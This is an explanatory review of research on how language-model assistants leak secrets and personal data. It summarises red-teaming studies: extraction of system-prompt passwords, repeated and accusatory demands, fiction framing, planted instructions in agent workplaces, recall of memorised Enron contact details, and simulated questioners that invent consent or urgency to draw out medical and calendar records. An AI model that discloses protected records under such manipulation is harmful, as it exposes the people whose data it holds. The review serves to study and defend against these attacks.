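Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain requests, but under pressure it failed to keep the secret or the password in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 2 per cent for Pro. GPT-4o kept every secret, partly by refusing people who had the password. Even without pressure, it failed about one authorised user in six. Under pressure, its success rate with authorised users fell to 37.8 per cent, but that figure overstates the harm to honest customers, because these users sent their password inside the same manipulative text, which few real customers would do.

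This text combined fiction with direct orders and a false claim about the rules. The combination worked on some models, but the results can't show which of the three elements was responsible.

A model that withstands one fixed text may still leak to a questioner who can try something else. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random code to protect and had an AI attacker, steered by a researcher, try to extract it. The attacker obtained the code from 296 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifty held out, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the remaining 17 were unusable for the test. The newest models from the leading companies seem more resistant, although Serpa and colleagues stress that withstanding their attempts does not prove a model secure. They also warn that a model may treat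 a meaningful secret differently from a random code. Each model's test ended at its first leak, so the study can't rank the tactics.

Sam and colleagues also tested longer conversations, in which the user has to supply between two and ten passwords, one per turn, and the unauthorised user gets one of them slightly wrong. Most models made more mistakes with unauthorised users as the number of passwords grew, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed accurate. Because each extra turn also added a password to check, the increase in mistakes may be due mostly to the harder checking rather than the length of the conversation.

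Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leak secrets through that reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret or password in its replies to plain requests, but it often mentioned the password in the summary of its reasoning. An operator who displays that summary could therefore expose a password that the model correctly refused to reveal in its reply.

*MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, added a false claim of authorisation, without a password, to 73 questions that the assistant should have declined. The claim had no measurable effect because the models already disclosed 94 to 99 per cent of the protected facts without it. The test therefore does not show whether the claim would work on a model that refuses more often.

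### Asking again

The user does not respond to a refusal in either *PrivDrift* or PasswordEval. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had the user ask twice. They tested whether ten models in a question-answering system would reveal the system's instructions and the documents it had retrieved on news, medicine, law or finance. In the first message, the user asked an ordinary question and then told the model to print the text it had received. In the second, the user repeated that demand, either alone or with a complaint that the model had failed to comply.

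When the user only repeated the demand, the average attack success rate rose from 17.3 per cent in the first turn to 47.2 per cent in the second. When he also complained, it rose from 17.5 to 86.5 per cent. GPT-4 barely leaked in the first turn, but in the second it leaked in 22.5 per cent of runs after simple repetition and in every run after the complaint. Two of the ten models, Gemini and Claude 2.1, leaked less often with the complaint than without it. Gemini leaked in 43 per cent of runs with the complaint and 53 per cent without, and Claude 2.1 in 71 and 78 per cent.

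The gap between the two second messages is good evidence that the complaint itself had an effect, since the first turns were alike. The rise from the first turn to the second is weaker evidence for persistence, because the first demand came with an ordinary question that the model could answer while ignoring the demand, whereas the second demand stood alone. Simhi and colleagues found the opposite tendency with harmful requests, where one refusal made the next more likely. The leakage runs also lacked any instruction to keep the material confidential, which Agarwal and colleagues tested separately as a defence. The models are also now old.

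Sampling more answers to the same request makes a leak more likely even when the user applies no pressure. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, sampled up to three answers per request and counted how often at least one leaked a fact from an unrelated part of the user's life. The share rose from 33.5 per cent with one answer to 59.5 per cent with three for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. If every request had carried the same risk, independently for each answer, the shares with three answers would have been about 71 and 4.4 per cent. The lower observed share for GPT-OSS-120B suggests that here too some requests are much riskier than others.

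### Longer conversations

A questioner can also persist by prolonging the conversation before the leak. The clearest test of conversation length involves a different kind of attacker, who never talks to the chatbot. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents into simulated workplaces where the user is honest. In this attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants a malicious instruction in a file, an email or a web page that the agent comes across while working.

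The full conversations have 64 turns. They begin with about 45 turns of ordinary work, and then the agent encounters the planted instruction. In the last 16 turns, the user asks for documents such as reports and email drafts, which give the agent chances to do what the attacker wants. The researchers also ran shorter versions of eight cases set in a finance department.

| Length of conversation | Attack success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attack success rate, GPT-5.1 |
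|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 turns | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 40 turns | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| 64 turns | 77.5% | 95.0% |

*CLAWSAFETY* attributes the rise to the context that builds up during routine work. After many turns, the agent has taken in the team's habits and procedures, and an instruction in a trusted file looks like one more of them. This explanation is plausible and fits the levelling-off after 40 turns. But the short versions also gave the agent fewer opportunities to do harm, because a ten-turn conversation has no room for sixteen requests for documents. Separating the two explanations would require lengthening the ordinary work while keeping the number of later requests fixed.

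Eight cases is a very small sample. Neither eight cases nor 24 runs (three trials per case) can produce a rate of 77.5 per cent, and the account of the length test does not explain the figure. The finance cases also include harms beyond leaks. In *ChatInject* (2025), which also tested planted instructions, the success rate stayed about level as the number of turns grew, though it was higher with time pressure than with negotiation. So the effect of length may depend on what the extra turns contain.

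A companion experiment in *CLAWSAFETY* kept the conversation length constant and varied how the apparent sender was identified. It used eight cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each containing five pieces of marked information. When the workplace files identified colleagues by name, and the name matched the sender of the malicious email, the agent leaked all 40 pieces. When the files and emails gave only job titles, it leaked 19, although the malicious content was otherwise identical. A familiar name made more difference here than 54 extra turns did in the finance cases, but the comparison is only suggestive because the samples are small.

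### Role-play on its own

Few experiments since 2023 isolate the effect of role-play on whether chatbots reveal private details. Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *PrivacyEvalClaw* that relatively few studies have examined jailbreaks for privacy at all. *PIG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It tested a range of known jailbreaks on models whose instructions contained details such as addresses, phone numbers and bank account numbers. One jailbreak sets the request inside layers of fiction, and the table compares it with what appears to be a plain request.

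| Model | Refused: plain | Refused: fiction | Obtained: plain | Obtained: fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 0% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.4% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 43.9% | 89.6% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 43.6% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 0% | 71.8% | 17.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.7% | 0% | 40.7% | 10.7% |

Framing requests as fiction reduced refusals in four of the six models but led only two to reveal more private details. GPT-4o stopped refusing altogether, yet in most cases it still didn't produce the detail, since a model can agree to write a story and leave out the real bank account number. Measuring only refusals would therefore have greatly overstated how much private information fiction extracts.

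The gain for GPT-4o is also tiny. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 35 questions, which would mean that fiction obtained five answers and the plain request three. When the models were instructed to follow privacy policies, the fiction obtained nothing from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Llama 3 8B, and about 8 per cent of the details from Mistral and Vicuna. A different jailbreak, which wraps the request in computer code, obtained 97.1 per cent from GPT-4o under the ordinary instructions, so the model was far from safe and this particular kind of fiction was just a poor way to extract the data.

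Role-play also makes leaks harder to count. Nakka and colleagues collected 125,000 replies to jailbreaks that asked for private details, and found that automated judges often disagreed about them, partly because some counted details inside fictional narratives and others did not. On 350 replies labelled by people, the majority verdict of twelve safety classifiers matched the human label only 51 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The best single language model acting as a judge matched it 80 per cent of the time. The text alone doesn't show whether a phone number recited by a character in a story is real or invented, but researchers who plant a known secret can check.

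### How the three tactics compare

The evidence is best for pressure, and the effect depends on the kind of pressure. In eight of the ten models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, accusing the model of disobeying raised leaks well above the level from simple repetition. Urgency changed the *PrivDrift* rates by a few points, and in one model it lowered them. A model trained to resist urgent pleas may therefore still leak when it is accused of disobeying or told something false about the rules.

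It is well established that role-play got ChatGPT in 2023 to answer questions it otherwise refused. The evidence on whether role-play also gets chatbots to reveal details held in the context is limited and mixed. PasswordEval combined fiction with other instructions, and the layered stories in *PIG* often produced a story without the secret. Neither resembles the game that Maria's manager proposed, in which the role itself involves reading out the information. An experiment could easily test that game by having the same unauthorised person ask the same question about the same record inside and outside it.

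Persistence raises the total chance of a leak because it gives the user more attempts, as *PersistBench* confirms. It is still unclear whether each further turn is more dangerous than the last, because Agarwal and colleagues changed the form of the request between turns, and the longer conversations in *CLAWSAFETY* contained more opportunities for harm. The result on changing the subject is firmer. Up to six unrelated turns did not reliably make any of the three models less likely to repeat information from earlier in the conversation, so a user should start a new conversation before handing a shared device to someone else.

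## Experiments on personal data memorised in training

Memorised data is harder to study than a secret that researchers have put in the context, because nobody can look up a phone number in a trained model's weights. If a real number appears in a reply, the model may have recalled it from training, copied it from earlier in the conversation or guessed it correctly.

### How a model comes to reproduce a phone number

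A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word, in a large collection of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called *weights*, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Suppose 500 emails in the collection end with the same signature, a name followed by a phone number. Training on each copy makes those digits more probable after that name. A user who types the start of the signature may then get the rest, even though the weights hold no list of phone numbers.

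The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the number takes five tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the model completes the number correctly 59 per cent of the time. If each has a probability of 0.1, the model does so once in 100,000 attempts.

A text is easier to extract when the training data contains more copies of it, when the model is larger, and when the prompt includes more of the original text. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* cites measurements by Carlini and colleagues in which the amount of extractable text grew roughly with the logarithm of each factor, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A longer prompt helps because it fits fewer continuations. "Call Anna on" could precede thousands of numbers, but the full opening of one particular email probably precedes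 only one. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text.

Someone asking a model for phone numbers may have the text that came just before a number in the training data, only the owner's name, or no particular person in mind. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) treats success in each situation as a separate form of memorisation because the privacy implications differ. Huang and colleagues, whose work *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* builds on, found that an older family of models gave email addresses more readily when prompted with the original text than with the owner's name. This offers private individuals some reassurance, because a stranger looking for Maria's number usually has her name but not the emails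 she once wrote. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, adds that models often blur rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well they can reconstruct details unique to one person.

### Telling recall from a good guess

A model can correctly produce an email address that was not in its training data if the address follows a pattern, as the Enron addresses did in the ChatGPT experiment by Li and colleagues. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with ordinary text. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text.

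When the researchers checked only the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54 per cent of the passages it had seen and about 1.84 per cent of unseen passages. Prediction alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When they checked 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation. Phone numbers and email addresses are short, so a single correct one proves little.

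Cooper and colleagues propose a *matched comparison* to deal with this. A tester measures the probability the model assigns to the suspected number, then does the same for, say, 99 comparable numbers that could not have been in the training data. If the suspected number was not in the training data either, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking above all 99. The result depends on how closely the numbers match, so the comparison numbers should have the same area code and format as the suspected one, and the tester should ask for them in the same way.

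Memorised text can also be impossible to extract in practice. By this kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a questioner with 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3 per cent of the book. Some memorised passages were so unlikely to be generated that extracting them would take more attempts than anyone could make. Cooper and colleagues did not test personal data, but a model could likewise have measurably memorised a phone number that no realistic questioner could extract.

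### Ten-turn conversations about Enron staff

*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* introduces CRELT, a method for counting how many memorised contact details a chatbot gives out as a conversation proceeds. The researchers used three open models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, whose public training data includes the Enron emails. They compiled a list of 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from those emails.

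Each conversation had ten turns. The questioner opened with the first twelve words of a real Enron email. These words always came from the header, which lists the sender and recipients. In the other nine turns, the questioner sent unfinished phrases of the kind that come before contact details. These phrases were fixed in advance.

The researchers varied two settings, retrieval (on or off) and history (kept or cleared). With retrieval on, the software added two Wikipedia passages to the input at every turn, from a collection that contained nothing on the list. The model always received the new message and any retrieved passages, and with history kept it also received all the earlier turns. They ran 200 conversations for each combination, three times over.

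A reply counted as a disclosure only if it contained an item that exactly matched one on the list, did not appear in the model's input at that turn, and had not already been produced by the model in the same conversation. For example, if the opening header contains Anna's address and the model repeats it, the reply doesn't count because the model may have copied the address from its input. If the model then gives Ben's address in turn 2 and again in turn 5, that address counts once. If it also gives a new phone number in turn 7, the conversation scores two.

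The rule against counting addresses already supplied in the input removed 53 per cent of the raw matches for GPT-J-6B, 36 per cent for Pythia-6.9B and 29 per cent for Pythia-12B. Nearly all the removed matches were addresses from the opening header, which listed 3.9 addresses on average. Without the rule, the apparent leakage of GPT-J-6B would have more than doubled.

### The effect of keeping the history

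The table gives the average number of counted details per conversation. The ratios are averages over the three runs.

| Model | Retrieval | History cleared | History kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | On | 0.13 | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | On | 0.29 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-12B | On | 0.33 | 1.16 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | Off | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Off | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
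| Pythia-12B | Off | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

With retrieval on, keeping the conversation history multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9. GPT-J-6B disclosed 107 different details over 200 conversations with the history kept and 24 with it cleared, so the increase wasn't just a few items being repeated. The gap was similarly wide for the Pythia models.

Clearing the entire history cut disclosure by 72 to 79 per cent. When the researchers kept only the most recent turn, disclosure was 104 to 125 per cent of its level with the full history. Shortening the history to save space would therefore not improve privacy in this setting. Clearing it completely would, but the chatbot couldn't then resolve a reference such as "the same day" in the next message.

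The experiment did not test why a single turn has so much influence. One possibility is that a model given two encyclopaedia passages and a short phrase tends to continue in that style, while a single earlier exchange full of email text is enough to make it write emails again.

Retrieval itself lowered disclosure by 74 to 83 per cent with history cleared and by 26 to 38 per cent with it kept. Much of this reduction came from adding text to the model's input, whatever the text was about. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length from the same collection, the random passages produced 91 to 99.5 per cent of the reduction with history cleared and 47 to 78 per cent with it kept, although the second estimate is less certain. These results do not apply to a chatbot like the clinic's, where the retrieved documents are themselves the private records.

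Without retrieval, the history mattered much less. Keeping the history increased disclosure for GPT-J-6B, made almost no difference for Pythia-6.9B and reduced disclosure for Pythia-12B. The counting rule explains the drop for Pythia-12B. When the history is kept, the opening header stays in the input for all ten turns, so any address in it is not counted when the model produces it. When the researchers also counted copied items, the ratio for Pythia-12B rose from 0.84 to about 1.1.

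The wording of particular turns also affected these averages. With history cleared and retrieval off, both Pythia models disclosed many of their items in turns 8 and 10, where the questioner mentioned Enron by name. In an extra run, the models always chose the most probable next token and gave the same replies to these phrases in every conversation. Pythia-12B then disclosed the same three details 200 times, and its average rose to 3.4 per conversation. The average can therefore be high even if very few people are affected.

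### Persistence and other ways of asking

CRELT also tested a scripted form of persistence. From the second turn on, the questioner added up to three words from the model's last reply to each fixed phrase, to make it seem like a follow-up. With retrieval on, this lowered disclosure in five of the six comparisons and raised it from 0.13 to 0.14 items in the sixth. With retrieval off and history cleared, it lowered average disclosure from 1.68 to 0.34 items for Pythia-6.9B and from 1.87 to 1.13 for Pythia-12B. The added words probably broke up the phrases that matched the memorised emails.

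Repeated demands like those Agarwal and colleagues tested might overcome a model's refusals, but the CRELT models had no refusal training. A human questioner who noticed which phrases worked would also reuse them, but the script could not.

In another experiment, the questioner used one of three approaches: asking turn by turn about one of 18 named Enron employees, showing the model an invented staff record and asking for more like it, or trying to steer retrieval towards company directories. Asking about a named person produced the fewest details, between 0.18 and 0.45 per conversation, compared with between 0.58 and 2.88 for the other two approaches. Retrieval didn't clearly increase disclosure under any approach, and usually reduced it. The difference between approaches matters to the 18 employees because the two that disclosed more yield contact details of whoever the model happens to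 have memorised, rather than of a chosen target.

### How many of the Enron details were guesses

The models could have built many of the Enron addresses from names in the conversation. With retrieval on and history kept, 42 to 54 per cent of the counted addresses consisted of words already visible in the input or the reply. After the researchers excluded these addresses, keeping the history still multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.4.

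They also estimated that someone who always got the first six digits of a phone number right and picked the last four at random would hit a number on the list 4 to 7 per cent of the time. Of the new phone numbers that the models produced, 21 to 41 per cent were on the list. For Enron email addresses, the models were right 37 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with at most 13 per cent for addresses built from names in the conversation. The models must have recalled a good share of these numbers and addresses, but the comparison can't show which ones.

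A questioner without the list would be in a worse position than these figures suggest. Across the main experiment, only 18 to 28 per cent of the new email addresses and 21 to 40 per cent of the new phone numbers were on the list, and he couldn't tell which. Disclosures were also counted without checking whether a number belonged to the person named beside it. A real number attached to the wrong name would therefore still count, though it could harm the number's owner in a different way.

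The largest limitation is that GPT-J and Pythia are *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The experiment therefore measures how the conversation affects recall, but not whether a conversation can overcome a refusal. The researchers needed models with public training data because outsiders can't apply CRELT without knowing what a model was trained on. The emails are also more than twenty years old and come from a single company whose staff appear in them repeatedly, so a private person whose number appeared once on a forum may face a much lower risk.

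### Models trained as assistants

Extraction is rarer from models trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, a process researchers call *alignment*. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) looked for any memorised text, not just personal data. They collected 500 replies from each model and searched public training collections for passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched part of a reply.

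The researchers observed that Llama 2 70B went through a stretch of unusually high uncertainty about the next token before it drifted from its instructions and began to reproduce training text. They therefore built nonsensical inputs that kept the model uncertain. On three unaligned models, between 6.0 and 22.2 per cent of the replies to these inputs contained memorised text.

Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B gives the best measure of the effect of alignment. With the same kind of input, 22.2 per cent of the base model's replies contained memorised text, compared with 1.2 per cent of the chat version's. Methods from earlier research also recovered little memorised text from aligned models, with rates between 0 and 1.4 per cent.

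Alignment had made the models much less likely to recite memorised text but had not deleted it from the weights. Ko and colleagues weakened the alignment by training the aligned models further on questions paired with the wrong answers. The recitation rate then rose to 3.0 per cent for the Llama 2 chat model and ranged from 2.8 to 6.0 per cent across three aligned models. If up to ten of the 50 tokens could differ, the range was 8.6 to 18.8 per cent.

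An ordinary chatbot user can't do this, because building the inputs and retraining the model require access to its weights. The researchers suggest a simpler version might work on commercial models whose developers let customers train them further, but left that for future work. The match rates also don't measure the chance of obtaining someone's phone number, because the matches were long passages, often factual summaries and formal documents.

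### Models trained on users' conversations

Developers also train models on what people type into chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all of them used customers' chats for training by default. These chats can contain details that were never on the web.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested whether such details can be recovered. They started with medical and legal questions from Reddit and gave the people asking them invented identities. They then extended each exchange with tasks that needed personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. Next they *fine-tuned* an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these conversations, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small, specialised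 collection of text. Because the identities were invented, the model could not have learned them before fine-tuning.

The questioner in this test knows a person's name and wants their city, email address or date of birth. He uses the model's next-token probabilities to rank candidate answers. For cities and dates of birth, he also lowers the rank of answers the model would give for anyone, such as a very common city. For the medical conversations, the table shows how often the right answer was among his top 50 candidates.

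| Questioner knows | Detail sought | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Name and the conversation, personal details removed | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Name and the conversation, personal details removed | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Name and the conversation, personal details removed | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

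The model had not seen the conversations before fine-tuning, so its correct answers at that stage were guesses, and the increase afterwards is what fine-tuning added. This comparison separates memorisation from guessing better than most tests do. The figures before fine-tuning also show how easy emails and cities are to guess. When given only a name, the model would have got about half of its correct email addresses right without fine-tuning.

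Larger models memorised more. After fine-tuning, the share of email addresses found among the top five candidates fell by 0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, but rose by 4.8 points in the 7-billion version and by 13.8 points in the 14-billion version. In Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, fine-tuning raised the share found among the top 50 candidates from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent when the questioner knew only the name.

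Showing the model eight public pairs of names and addresses before asking for email addresses roughly halved the success rate, from 15.9 to 8.0 per cent. The pairs came from an unrelated collection and revealed no useful pattern, unlike the examples in the Enron tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Finding a detail among fifty candidates does not show that a chatbot would disclose it in conversation, where a user sees one answer and no probabilities. The experiment also made memorisation more likely than it might be in practice. Furukawa and Oprea put the invented details in the assistant's replies, because this type of training directly teaches the model to reproduce the replies but not the user's messages. The model also saw each conversation about five times. A detail that a real user typed once and the chatbot never repeated would probably be harder to recover. None of the attacks used several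 turns of persuasion, so it remains untested whether conversation makes these details easier to extract.

### Recall or search in commercial chatbots

Many commercial chatbots can search the web, so a reply with someone's correct address may come from a page the chatbot has just fetched. In that case, removing the page may be enough to protect the person. But if the address is in the model's weights, it will stay there after the page is removed, until the developer retrains or otherwise alters the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that the weights don't change during ordinary use.

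Telling a chatbot not to search is a weak way to ensure that its answers come from training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) used this instruction when asking Llama 3.2 for people's birthdays, email addresses and homes. The instruction is harmless if the model has no search tool, but a commercial product may have one and use it anyway. Testers of such products should switch search off in the settings, or use the developer's API without giving the model any tools. They should also start a new conversation with memory disabled, in case a stored profile contains the requested information.

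If the address still appears, the chatbot didn't find it by searching, but it may have guessed. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which tested how models use what they know about public figures, included invented names and checked them against the database Wikidata to exclude anyone notable. Invented names are also a useful check in tests for private details. If a chatbot confidently gives phone numbers for twenty invented people, the number it gives for a real person is little evidence of recall unless it is correct and hard to guess.

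Getting the same phone number repeatedly doesn't prove that a chatbot memorised it either. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that experts could not tell whether the chatbots had recalled one man's number or invented it, although a web search for it found nothing. One expert, José Hernández-Orallo, pointed out that models don't produce digits perfectly at random, so some invented numbers may come up often. The failed search doesn't rule out recall, because a page containing the number may have disappeared after the developer collected the training data.

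A failure to answer is equally inconclusive. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested commercial models on general facts and estimated that GPT-5.2 had stored 92.6 per cent of them. It recalled only 57.8 per cent when it answered directly and 76.3 per cent when it could reason first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98.2 per cent and recalled 74.3 per cent directly. If personal details behave like general facts, a chatbot that fails to produce Maria's number may produce it when someone words the question differently or lets it reason first. But a private number that appeared once or twice in training is probably stored much less firmly than these quiz-style facts.

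Outsiders can't run CRELT on these commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data. A developer could search its own training data for the number, then compare the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to similar numbers that aren't in the data.

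## Simulated adversaries questioning assistants that hold private records

Researchers can test assistants that hold private records in their context by having a second language model ask the questions. PrivDrift and PasswordEval used fixed messages, whereas a simulated questioner adapts each message to the assistant's replies, much as Maria's manager did.

### How an adversarial audit works

One model plays the assistant and receives a task, a person's records and, in most audits, rules about what it may share. A second model plays the questioner and is told which fact to obtain, but not its value. A third model is given the true value and judges from the conversation whether the assistant revealed it.

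The judge is necessary because a questioner who asks about a stranger's family illnesses can't tell whether the answer is true, whereas someone who tries to get a chatbot to write a swear word can see whether they succeeded.

Some audits also simulate the data subject. In Zhang and Yang's *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), one model sends private information to the assistant through a mock email or messaging service, and another then tries to get it from the assistant. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same three parties and tags each private item with an identifier, such as a number, so that the judge can recognise it in the messages.

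### The CMPL audit

Das and colleagues tested their method, Conversational Manipulation for Privacy Leakage (CMPL), in two settings with invented records. In one, the assistant works for a hospital and answers an insurance agent's questions about a claim. It may discuss the patient's latest visit, current conditions and insurance policy, but not family medical history or past mental health treatment. In the other, the assistant uses someone's calendar to arrange a job interview. It may reveal free time slots but not what fills the others, such as confidential meetings or interviews with other employers. Its instructions put protecting private information ahead of being helpful.

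The questioner has several components, all running on the same model with different instructions. A planner reads the conversation and decides what to try, and a question writer turns the plan into a polite, plausible message. For some secrets, a predictor also guesses the answer from what the assistant has said so far. A separate auditor, which serves as the judge, checks for a leak after every turn. The conversation ends when the auditor finds a leak, the assistant completes its task or 100 turns have passed.

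Das and colleagues compared two planners. The first lists three to six sub-goals and works through them in order. The second, which they call reactive, chooses a tactic for only the next message and reconsiders after each reply.

In an excerpt from an insurance conversation, the questioner seeks the patient's family medical history. It asks the assistant to confirm any lifestyle or family factors so that the claim covers all risks. The assistant mentions moderate exercise and says the record shows no family history of coronary artery disease. The planner marks this sub-goal as done and moves on to genetic testing. The question writer then refers to new guidelines under which insurers sometimes require hereditary markers, and asks whether the record contains any. The assistant replies that the record mentions an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side, and the auditor records a leak.

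The assistant had arguably broken its rules one turn earlier, because the absence of heart disease in a family is also family medical history. The two answers are hard to reconcile, so an insurer might have learned something private and still been misinformed.

The table gives the attack success rates for 20 people in each setting. One of the two earlier methods used for comparison sends messages that don't build on one another, and the other holds a conversation.

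| Secret | Earlier method, separate messages | Earlier method, conversation | CMPL, list of sub-goals | CMPL, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% or 45% | 45% or 35% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Two passages of the paper are inconsistent about which planner achieved 35 per cent for confidential meetings and which achieved 45. In conversations with an honest insurance agent or interviewer, the assistants usually finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing.

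The calendar results are the clearest evidence that the questioner's skill matters. An assistant that appeared completely safe under both earlier methods leaked secrets about half the time under CMPL. The advantage for family medical history is much less certain. CMPL's reactive planner succeeded with 15 of the 20 patients, and the earlier conversational method with 11. With so few patients, the planner's 75 per cent success rate is compatible with a true rate between about 53 and 89 per cent. Das and colleagues count 16,000 data points in their main results, but these are turns from at most 160 conversations, and turns in the same conversation are not independent.

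The comparison with separate messages also favours CMPL, because the researchers chose the assistant's safety instructions partly for how well they had resisted that earlier method. The assistant was always the same open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, so the results are weak evidence of how often other assistants would leak, particularly the much stronger models released since.

### Stronger questioners and better instructions

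Das and colleagues also changed the model that played the questioner while keeping the assistant the same. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, using the list of sub-goals to pursue family medical history, succeeded with 11 of 20 patients (55 per cent). One with 70 billion weights succeeded with 18 (90 per cent), a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. An assistant that passes an audit today could therefore fail the same audit when a better questioner is available.

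Zhang and Yang found much less benefit from a stronger questioner. They scored each conversation from 0 to 100 per cent, giving higher scores when more items leaked or leaked sooner, so the scores aren't attack success rates. Replacing the questioner's model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the larger GPT-4.1 raised the average score only from 31.2 to 33.0 per cent. The same change to the assistant lowered it from 31.2 to 16.5 per cent. Their questioner had only a basic instruction to obtain the information, whereas CMPL's had to plan over many turns. A larger model may help more with planning.

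The questioner's instructions made a far greater difference. In five scenarios where the assistant had leaked little, Zhang and Yang had another model study the conversations and repeatedly rewrite the instructions. The average score rose from 3.4 to 76.0 per cent, with GPT-4.1 mini still playing both parts. The new instructions told the questioner to claim that the data subject had consented and that the matter was urgent.

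The researchers then improved the assistant's instructions in the same way, and the score fell to 2.5 per cent. Rewriting the questioner's instructions again raised it to 42.2 per cent. The questioner now sent a message giving consent in the data subject's name, then relied on that consent in its next request. An audit with a fixed questioner would have missed this weakness.

### Secrets inferred from the conversation

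For mental health conditions, Das and colleagues also counted implicit leaks, where the predictor inferred the diagnosis from clues. The questioner with a list of sub-goals succeeded with 70 per cent of patients, and the reactive questioner with 60 per cent.

These figures may include some lucky guesses, because depression is common and a predictor that often guesses it will sometimes be right without any evidence from the conversation. For one patient, the predictor initially gave the correct diagnosis, adjustment disorder, but general talk about depression led it to switch to a wrong one, which it gave even more consistently.

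The success rate can also understate what a questioner learns. In some conversations that never counted as leaks, the predictor's probability for the true diagnosis rose at some point by as much as 90 percentage points. An employer might act on such a suspicion even if it didn't meet the auditor's threshold.

### When leaks occurred and which tactics came before them

The planners also differed in when they obtained secrets. For confidential meetings, the estimated risk per turn with the planner that used a list of sub-goals rose at first, peaked after 10 to 20 turns and then fell. With the reactive planner, the risk was highest at the start and then declined. This fits how they work, since the reactive planner seeks the secret immediately, while the other takes preparatory steps first.

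The estimates are averages over all the turns so far, and they are based on very few events, since one planner obtained seven of these secrets and the other nine. The peak at 10 to 20 turns is therefore weak evidence about when an assistant is most vulnerable, and it doesn't apply to the reactive planner that achieved the 75 per cent success rate.

Most of the successful questioning used fairly ordinary tactics. A language model labelled the tactics in the conversations that produced leaks, and pointed, systematic questions made up 40 to 50 per cent of the labels. Broad questions about the topic and outright requests for the secret made up 20 to 30 per cent each. Questioners occasionally appealed to authority or gathered clues gradually, mostly in the insurance setting, where there was more to talk about. They also steered away from completing the task, which would have ended the conversation.

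These shares show which tactics the questioners used most. Determining which worked best would also require knowing how often each tactic appeared in conversations that failed.

### Do more capable assistants leak more?

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested seven models from leading companies on 611 privacy attacks. The assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 invented people, and can search that person's emails, calendar, medical history and bank transactions. It negotiates with an outside agent that represents a service provider and tries to obtain private details. GPT-5 judged whether the assistant's messages contained any of these details.

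The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, and how much of the required travel plan each assistant completed.

| Model | Attack success, travel | Attack success, all three settings | Travel plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 37.9% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | not reported | 65.3% |
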